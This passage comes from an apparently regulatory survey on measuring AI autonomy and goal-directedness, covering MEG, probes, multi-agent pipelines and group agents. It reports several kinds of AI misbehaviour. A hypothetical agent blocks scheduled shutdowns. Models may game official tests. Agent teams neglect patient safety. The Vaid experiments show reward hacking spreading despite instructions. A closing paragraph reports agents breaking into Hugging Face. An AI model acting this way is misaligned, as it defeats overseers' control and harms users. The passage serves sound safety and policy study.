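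Testers should therefore vary the character the model plays as well as the task. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers told models different things about what they were, and this affected which interventions the models resisted and whether they preferred to have more copies of themselves.

### Separating goals from autonomy

The table applies the main tests to one example of each combination of high and low autonomy and goal-directedness.

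| System | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | A goal predicts it best | Adapts by itself if its actions have new effects | Represents the outcomes it pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Low | Low | No | No | No |
| Chess engine that moves only when asked | Low | High | Yes, on the board | Not usually | If it looks ahead |
| Script that copies files every night | High | Low | No | No | No |
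| Overnight billing agent | High | High | Yes | If it learns of the change | Disputed |

Dung uses the calculator to show that a machine can do something reliably without having a goal. Saying that a calculator wants to get sums right doesn't help us predict what it will display.

Dung would describe the autonomy of the last two systems differently, because on Dung's account a system is autonomous only if it can start acting without being prompted. By that standard, the overnight agent is no more autonomous than a chatbot, because it waits for an instruction at six in the evening. For oversight, what the agent does between that instruction and the morning matters more than whether it can start on its own.

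The tests give the same results for the calculator and the script, and differ most on the chess engine. A rule that required both autonomy and goals would exclude the chess engine whichever test it used, because a person decides when the engine moves. Combining the two criteria therefore avoids some of the philosophical disputes.

A system can run unattended while its goals are in doubt. Consider a recommendation system that learned by reinforcement to keep people watching, and whose developer then stopped its learning. That goal may predict its choices very well, and Butlin would count it as an agent. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the finished system probably isn't one, because it would go on making the same recommendations even if they began to drive viewers away.

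## How goal-directedness is measured

A regulator ruling on that recommendation system would want a number. Orseau and colleagues' method gives the probability that a system is an agent. Later methods give a degree of goal-directedness, which a legal threshold would need. But their definitions of goal-directedness differ, and include how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, how much of its ability the system uses, and how its developer trained it.

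### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett, it measures how much assuming a goal helps an observer predict what a system does.

The calculation starts with a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one holds cheese, and moves left or right. The tester picks a candidate decision, here the mouse's move, and a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

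The tester then needs to know how a mouse with that goal would behave. If the tester assumed perfect play, only flawless agents would count as having goals. MEG instead considers every level of success the mouse could have, and at each level takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single decision, the most random behaviour has this form:

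$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

Here $d$ is the move, $s$ is what the mouse sees, $U$ is the utility, and $\beta$ is a "rationality parameter". At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the better move more and more often. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real behaviour best, and compares that prediction with a random guess:

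$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum is over all the system's decisions $D$, where $s_D$ is the information available to the system at decision $D$ and $n_D$ is the number of options it has.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction sets $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$ equal to 0.8, which gives $\beta = \log 2$. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

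Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. A system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it. The score also ignores direction, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69 too. The paper offers the option of making the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

The maximum score rises by 0.69 for each choice between two options. A legal threshold of 10 would therefore exclude any agent that made fewer than 15 such choices, however consistently it pursued its goal. A drafter could avoid this by setting the threshold as a percentage of the maximum. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 28% of the maximum.

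Often the tester doesn't know what the goal might be, as with a recommendation system that may be trying to change its users' tastes in some unknown way. The tester can then search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. The tester also may not have to wait long for evidence. If an agent affects next week's invoices only through tomorrow's state of the database, its score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for next week's invoices.

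### What the experiments found

The researchers tried MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, which is worth 10 points. It loses 10 points on the cliff along the top row and 1 point on every other square. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its chosen move.

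In one experiment, agents acted at random for part of the time. An agent that made 10% of its moves at random scored 2.4 for goal-directedness toward the environment's own reward, and one that made 50% at random scored 0.20. When the software searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the same agents scored 26.1 and 2.9. The choice of candidate goals therefore changed the score more than tenfold.

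In the other experiment the agents played as well as possible, and the researchers widened the goal from one square to four.

| Squares that count as the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores for the actual reward fell unevenly as the goal became easier. When many routes lead to success, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that counts only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does.

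In theory, the best-fitting score can't be lower than the score for the actual reward, provided the search covers that reward, but with a one-square goal it was lower. The search can settle on a second-best answer, so the paper treats its results as lower bounds.

An agent can get a low goal-directedness score for a goal that a regulator might worry about if that goal is easy to reach. For example, an agent trying to run up a billing firm's cloud-computing costs would score low for that goal, because almost any way of working through the night increases those costs.

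### What its limits would do to a legal threshold

The researchers list several limits of MEG, and each would cause trouble in a statute.

The score depends on which outcomes the tester measures. If the overnight agent is protecting its access to the server and the tester measures only the invoices, the score may be misleadingly low. Recording an outcome as yes or no, instead of in fine detail, can also change the score. A developer free to choose the variables could choose ones that keep its product under the threshold.

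If the tester counts the system's own actions as the outcome, the score is useless because any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum. This is the same problem as with the twitching robot. The researchers say that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. A tester would have to measure the text's effect on readers, which is much harder.

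Two almost identical systems can also get arbitrarily different scores. If they differ only in their first move, they may spend the rest of the run in different parts of the environment, where one is easier to predict than the other. A minor software update could therefore move a product across the threshold without changing how dangerous it is.

Records of ordinary use are not enough to calculate MEG. The tester also has to run other behaviours in the same environment to see what they would achieve, so an inspector would need a working copy of the billing firm's systems. The calculation may also be intractable for systems that large, and the published experiments ran on a laptop.

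Goal-directedness is harder to measure in agents that follow instructions, because their goal can seem to change with each request. Over a hundred different requests, the billing agent would seem to have no steady goal unless the tester included the instruction among the variables. The candidate goal would then be "do what the instruction asks".

The researchers advise reading a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the system has none. A high score might therefore be a fair reason to bring a system under a rule, but a low score would be a poor reason to exempt one.

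### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

MEG doesn't separate trying from succeeding. A mouse that badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell would score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal someone gives it. Their score is

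$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result it would get if it made full use of its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means that the model did no better than chance.

$R_{\text{full}}$ is hard to find. In the researchers' simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can learn their heights only by measuring them. Each reading is typically off by about 10%, but the number of readings is unlimited. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only for the height of one block and record its errors. They then estimate $R_{\text{full}}$ by simulating how tall the towers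 would be if the model chose its blocks with errors of that size. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's real towers 17 cm, the model's score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two thirds.

In the other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or build them while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. A final task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

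Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once.

The goal-directedness score differed from task performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given set of towers when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models on the full planning and building task, so it scored lower for goal-directedness. Longer conversations didn't explain most of the shortfall, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they did the whole task.

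The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a lasting propensity. Encouragement affected the score only moderately. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model performed well below its capability.

A threshold on this score would still be a strange way to choose systems for oversight. A weak model that fully uses its abilities can score 1, while a far more capable model that doesn't will score less. People also sometimes want an agent to leave an ability unused, such as the ability to make invoices add up by inventing a payment. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that many ethical principles depend on the end not justifying every means.

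They also measured only goals that came from the prompt, not from training. They left out reasoning models because these kept making up the environment's replies. The results are therefore a poor guide to the leading agents of late 2026, which usually reason at length before they act.

Fewer studies have examined the goals that models choose for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted an experiment from cognitive science to test how models choose goals. The models chose differently from people. Even Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in experiments, matched their choices poorly. This suggests that testers can't assume an agent with an open-ended instruction will pick the aims a person would. The experiment was about learning, though, and doesn't show whether the aims would be harmful.

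### Looking inside the model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the ways someone could produce a policy. One way is to choose its actions at random. Another is to invent a random reward function and find a policy that earns nearly the most reward possible. Their measure asks how much more likely the second method is to produce the policy in question:

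$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}$$

There are too many reward functions to check individually, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. A policy's score is $G = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the policy came from the reward-based source. If the classifier can't distinguish between the sources for a policy, $p = 0.5$ and the score is 1, while $p = 0.8$ gives a score of 4. In a stricter version, the reward functions give rewards in only a few situations, so a good policy has to plan several steps ahead to reach them.

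Tests of the measure used thousands of small artificial worlds, each with ten situations and four actions. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and kept more onward moves open. Earlier research had linked the same features to power-seeking, so the measure picks up something relevant to loss of control, at least in toy worlds.

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced reward with training feedback. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with feedback on every token (roughly, every word) and another with feedback on a single random token in each text. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, learned to tell the copies apart. It then correctly ranked models trained on a different set of mathematics problems by how dense their feedback was. They call these results preliminary.

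The probe detected how much feedback the models got in training. This doesn't establish goal-directedness, because both copies were learning to predict worked solutions, not to bring about an outcome. A regulator who wanted to know how a model was trained could ask the developer for the training records.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's actions with what it seemed to believe. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, find its way to a goal square through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, but it made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes.

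They then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It got about 70% of the squares right, and its estimates of the model's own position and the goal were usually close. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were the best moves in the reconstructed one, though the share was 37.4% in the densest mazes. A move that looks aimless may therefore be sensible given how the model has misread the maze, and a purely behavioural test would wrongly count it as evidence that the model has no goal. Some of the matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves.

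The researchers also put a useless key in some of the mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting. If so, a tendency from training was competing with the goal in the prompt, and a tester who measured only progress towards that goal would have seen a few unexplained errors.

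Altering the model's activity in a single layer did not change its moves, so the probe may have read information that the model wasn't using at that point to decide. It would be much harder to read the goals of an agent that works on a firm's accounts, because nobody can draw a correct map to compare with the probe's reading.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Arghal and colleagues traced some mistakes to the model misreading the maze. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' mistakes follow any pattern. Mistakes should be the same each time if a model is pursuing the wrong goal, but vary if it is a "hot mess".

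The researchers ran models on each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts, $\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$. Bias is the error of the average result, and variance is the scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if every failure is the same and 1 if the failures have no consistent direction.

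Suppose the billing agent's repair passes an automatic test in 70% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The average result is 0.3 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is the remaining 0.21, and the error-incoherence is $0.21/0.3 = 0.7$.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only because harder tasks take longer.

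Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions, such as erasing a customer's records.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at long tasks, the failure will look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results give that prediction only limited support, because the main tasks had known right answers and training objectives that the researchers believe were sound. They warn that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers train them towards a badly chosen objective, which is the case that worries people who fear loss of control.

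The measure also describes results, not aims. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that failed 95% of its attempts, each time by breaking the software in a different way, would score 0.05 and look very consistent.

Even so, the study gives drafters a reason not to make goal-directedness a condition of every duty. If the overnight agent erases the records through a random blunder, the customers lose as much as if it had erased them to reach a goal. An autonomy criterion covers both cases because the agent acted with nobody there to stop it.

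### The case that no measure is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its main argument is that behavior can't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow, and its run fits all of these. Further tests, such as swapping the cheese for cream cheese, can rule some out, but a finer, untested distinction always remains.

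A language model that blocks an administrator's access to its weights may be resisting that administrator or all outside interference, and a regulator would want to know which. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures built for one agent are harder to apply when two agents, such as two mice, react to each other's choices.

They are also sceptical of measuring goal-directedness by examining a system's internal processes, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different processes. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned only to look for something yellow, in a maze where the yellow thing is cheese.

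To test whether neural networks encode goals directly, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a fair test, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

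The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The classifiers took raw weights as input, and these can look very different in two networks that do the same thing. Xu and Rivera's probe and Arghal and colleagues' probe used activity instead, and both found a signal. Also, a network that sorts points probably has no goal in any sense that philosophers defend. The classifiers' failure is evidence against one way of looking for goals, while the argument about fine distinctions applies to all of them.

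*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning theory. It argues that anyone who says a system has agency must first make four choices, together called a reference frame. For the overnight billing agent, each choice has more than one plausible option.

- The observer has to draw a boundary around the system. It could contain the model alone, the model with its scaffold, or both together with the employee who wrote the instruction.
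- The observer has to decide what counts as the source of an action. A command could originate with the model or with the program that prompted it for another step.
- The observer has to decide which goals are meaningful, because otherwise even a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.
- The observer has to decide what counts as adapting. An agent with frozen weights responds differently to different files, but it could also be described as following one fixed rule throughout.

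A different choice at any of these points can change the answer. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest that one could pick whichever predicts or explains best.

### Fixing the frame by convention

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry that goals are only an interpretation by arguing that a formal measure has to state which candidate objectives it uses, so anyone can see the interpretation and dispute it. Relatedly, a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be usable in law. A parked car is moving very fast relative to the sun, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road.

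A legislature or standards body could therefore define the system as the model with its scaffold and tools, list the outcomes that matter, specify a test environment, and set the threshold as a share of the maximum score. One listed outcome might be whether the agent is still running after a scheduled shutdown. In each trial, the agent either allows the shutdown or blocks it. An agent that blocked it in 90% of trials would have a MEG of 0.37, or 53% of the maximum. Any laboratory using the same test environment should get about the same figure.

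This partly answers the argument about fine distinctions. The regulator doesn't have to know whether the agent blocks shutdown to preserve itself or to finish the invoices, because people would struggle to stop it in either case.

But the example also shows that the score adds little once the frame is fixed. An agent that blocked half of the shutdowns would get a MEG of zero, because its behaviour would be no more predictable than a coin toss. An agent that never blocked one would get the maximum, unless the rule adopted the sign correction. The regulator would learn more from a plain count of blocked shutdowns. So for a short list of dangerous outcomes, a rule could use an ordinary propensity test without mentioning goals.

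Speed relative to the road is a good convention because it also determines how badly a car injures a pedestrian, but nobody has yet shown that a high goal-directedness score, in any frame, predicts accidents or loss of control. Everitt and colleagues say that goal-directedness would ideally be measured on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before anyone could treat it as a robust predictor. Their study used one simulated world of blocks. Until someone does that work, an inspector could use a score as one piece of evidence about a system that a rule already covers, but a legislator would have little reason to make coverage depend on it.

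A fixed test is also open to cheating. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that some of its diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. An AI developer could similarly train a model to score low on the official test, and a model that detected the test might score low without anyone intending it. Regulators could keep the test secret and change it often, but then developers couldn't work out before release whether the rule would cover their product.

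## Systems built from many models, tools and agents

Anyone testing an AI system first has to decide which components belong to it. This was easy for the billing firm's overnight agent, which was one model in one scaffold. Many products now combine several models, tools and agents into a composed system that behaves differently from each of its parts, so an inspector who examines and approves each part separately can miss what they do together.

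### A pipeline with no autonomous part

In a hypothetical example, a billing firm wants to pay less for the servers it rents and buys four components from four vendors.

- The searcher takes a question and returns a page of offers.
- The planner, a language model, reads some notes and names one next step.
- The writer turns that step into an email or an order form.
- The payment tool pays any order it receives, up to $200.

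An employee writes a short program, the scheduler, that runs the four in turn, adds their results to a file of notes and starts again. The first line of the file is "Cut our hosting bill by a third". Each cycle takes 20 minutes. The employee starts the scheduler at eight in the evening and goes home. By six the next morning, it has run 30 cycles with no one present.

None of the four components looks autonomous when an inspector tests it alone. Each waits for an input, does one short step and stops. The payment tool moves money, but its vendor designed it for staff who send every order by hand. The planner comes closest to having the overall aim, because the aim is in the notes it reads. But it keeps no memory between cycles, can't carry out its own suggestions, and would also suggest a next step if the first line of the notes asked for the opposite. The scheduler would repeat any four programs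 in any order.

The pipeline as a whole is autonomous and goal-directed. If a supplier refuses a discount, the pipeline records the refusal in the notes and tries something else in the next cycle. The same persistence distinguished the overnight agent from the backup script.

Tests of single steps also understate the risk. If one cycle in a hundred makes a bad payment, and the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one bad payment in a night of thirty cycles is $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$. In practice, a wrong note can cause errors in later cycles, so the errors may fall on fewer nights, with more on each. The $200 limit per payment understates the possible loss too, since thirty payments can total $6,000.

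### Where to draw the boundary

Abel and colleagues put the system's boundary first among the choices an observer must make. A rule could draw that boundary in at least four ways.

| Boundary | What an inspector would assess | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The planner's language model | The scheduler, the tools and the permissions |
| Product | Each component as its vendor sells it | The combination, which nobody sells |
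| Operator | Everything the billing firm runs | Interactions with other firms' systems |
| Causal effect | Everything that helped bring about a payment | Nothing in principle, but it has no natural end |

The product boundary works well when one company sells the whole loop, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. It fails for the pipeline because the employee built the important part in an afternoon. The operator boundary covers the pipeline and identifies someone who can answer for it, but it also covers the firm's payroll software and anything else the firm runs. And if the server company uses its own agent to negotiate prices, the two firms' agents may together produce behaviour that neither operator can fully see. The rent-setting algorithm that Chan and colleagues described raises the same problem, with many landlords instead of two firms.

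Drawing the boundary by causal effect would cover these cases, but it would also include the people who wrote the websites the searcher reads, because they helped cause the payments. The rule needs a stopping point, so it could follow each output only until it reaches meaningful human involvement, and treat everything before that point as one system. In the pipeline, the outputs loop through all four components and the scheduler without it, so the five programs count as one system. If an employee properly reviewed each payment, that review would break the loop.

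The operator could usually draw this map from its own logs, but the map would be incomplete wherever a loop passed through another firm. Vendors couldn't draw it because they don't know what their customers connect their products to.

### Two mice

Choosing a larger unit makes goal-directedness harder to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they choose at the same time. Scores such as MEG rely on a causal model in which influence runs in one direction, which lets the tester break the overall probability into a series of simpler ones. Here each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so the model contains a loop and the tester can't break the probability up this way.

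If the mice are competing, b also has to interpret what a does. When a moves away from the cheese, it might be bluffing or it might have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, b has to know how a makes decisions, which depends on what a expects b to do. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The tester also has to assume at the start that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, though a regulator may want to find out which.

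The pipeline is easier to inspect than the mice in one respect, because its components take turns. An inspector with time-stamped logs can put the thirty cycles in order, and no event will depend on a later one. This removes the loop from the diagram, although the diagram would be very large for hundreds of agents that message one another all night.

A variant of the mouse example shows a different problem, which logs of a single part can't solve. Suppose the cheese drops only if both mice press the same one of two levers, and both have learned to follow a light that flashes left or right at random. An observer who hasn't noticed the light and records only one mouse would see random presses and give that mouse a goal-directedness score of zero, while recording both would show that they always press the same lever. Their shared goal is visible only when their choices are compared, and the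 inspector has to know to compare them.

### Services that add up to an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends in detail the idea that many limited parts might be safer than one general agent. He proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI consists of many services that each perform a task. A translation service, for example, could become superhuman without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given. Services that do AI research would develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and no single agent would need to run everything.

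*Comments on CAIS*, a summary and critique, describes each service as bounded in its task and resources, relatively specialised, and focused on its current episode of work. Together, the services could still outperform people at a wide range of tasks. Drexler expected such services to reduce or avoid the classic risks of a single powerful agent, and argued that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

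Combining bounded services need not produce an agent, but a particular combination might still behave like one. A service that is good at combining the others for any task needs a broad understanding of the world, and if it pursues a long-term goal, it can use them all as its tools. In the pipeline, even a planner with no memory was enough to produce agent-like behaviour once a scheduler kept calling it. The safety of bounded services therefore depends on how people connect them. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study.

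A LessWrong summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, raises a different objection. It predicts that a single general agent will outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone can build one. It also argues that the world would not automatically be safe without such an agent, because AI systems would still take high-impact actions.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, agree with Drexler about how general ability might arise but are more worried about it. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. Agent A, which is given the task, sends B to find company filings,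 C to extract the figures and D to run code that analyses the trends, then writes the summary itself.

They expect this partly because the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialised agents and software that sends each job to the right one. The change could be gradual, or sudden if a better program for distributing the work appears. They also cite the short time horizons of the models then available, mostly under three hours on software tasks. That argument has weakened as horizons have grown, but the argument from cost doesn't depend on short horizons.

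A patchwork of agents might have no release date on which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters in records of which agents work together. Both signs measure capability, so they could show that a group had become powerful without showing whether it was pursuing a goal.

### When a group has aims of its own

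Tomašev and colleagues draw on 2011 work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on human groups, such as companies, for the claim that a group agent can have representations and motivations distinct from those of its members. A vote shows how a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three AI agents vote on whether to pay an invoice, and the rule is to pay only if the goods arrived and the price is right.

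| | Goods arrived? | Price right? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the software counts votes on each of the two facts and then applies the rule, the group pays, even though two of its three members would have refused. An inspector who asked each agent separately about payment would wrongly predict that the group would refuse. Lawyers know the same problem from panels of judges.

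On this view, a group is more like an agent if it keeps a lasting record of its situation and aims, and acts on that record. The pipeline's file of notes contains both. A market differs because prices can coordinate thousands of buyers and sellers who each pursue their own ends, and nothing in the market needs to represent a shared aim. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form both kinds of structure. A criterion based on goals could cover the pipeline but would be hard to apply to the market, while one based on autonomy could cover both if someone could identify the market's operator.

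### Safe agents in less safe teams

Experiments published in November 2026 are directly relevant to whether testing one agent reveals much about a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent, and separately a team of nine agents running the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

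The instructions required software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible on the test set. Of its 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, 27 patients at $4,000 each and 73 at $500 each would average $1,445. The result therefore showed which goal the agents sacrificed.

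In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The researchers ran most set-ups about thirty times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

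The second task was to recommend news articles that would get many views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A regulator who knew how a model behaved alone, or even in one team, could not have predicted the other result. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and Opus 4.7 had some gap, but the other models had less.

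To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Each coder finished its own module as instructed, and none took responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

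A regression like this can't prove the cause, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The best supporting evidence is that changing who was responsible changed the outcome. When the manager gave one coder authority over the safety of the whole system, the sepsis score was 26 points higher than the ordinary team's, and adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. All the models came from one developer, so the size of these effects may differ for other developers' models.

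A change in how the agents divide the work could make a product much less safe even if the model, the tools and the task all stayed the same, which is awkward for a scope rule. Whoever designed the system can see that change, but the model's developer can barely see it.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents affect one another's behavior. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

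The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and these figures for that model come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

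The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An agent can learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Adding a note to an accepted record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents who read the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore came largely from the wording rather than from teamwork, and the behaviour then spread when agents saw a cheat accepted.

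Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, though, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% against 32%.

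The choice of model still matters a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Even so, these results are a problem for any rule that treats propensity as a fixed property of a model. The same weights produced cheating rates of 4% and 94%, depending on the contents of a shared file. A certificate based on solo tests would have been accurate for an agent working alone but badly wrong for the team, even though each agent's capability was the same in both settings.

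### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not yet know which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that a combination of its own models had carried out the intrusion while the company was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

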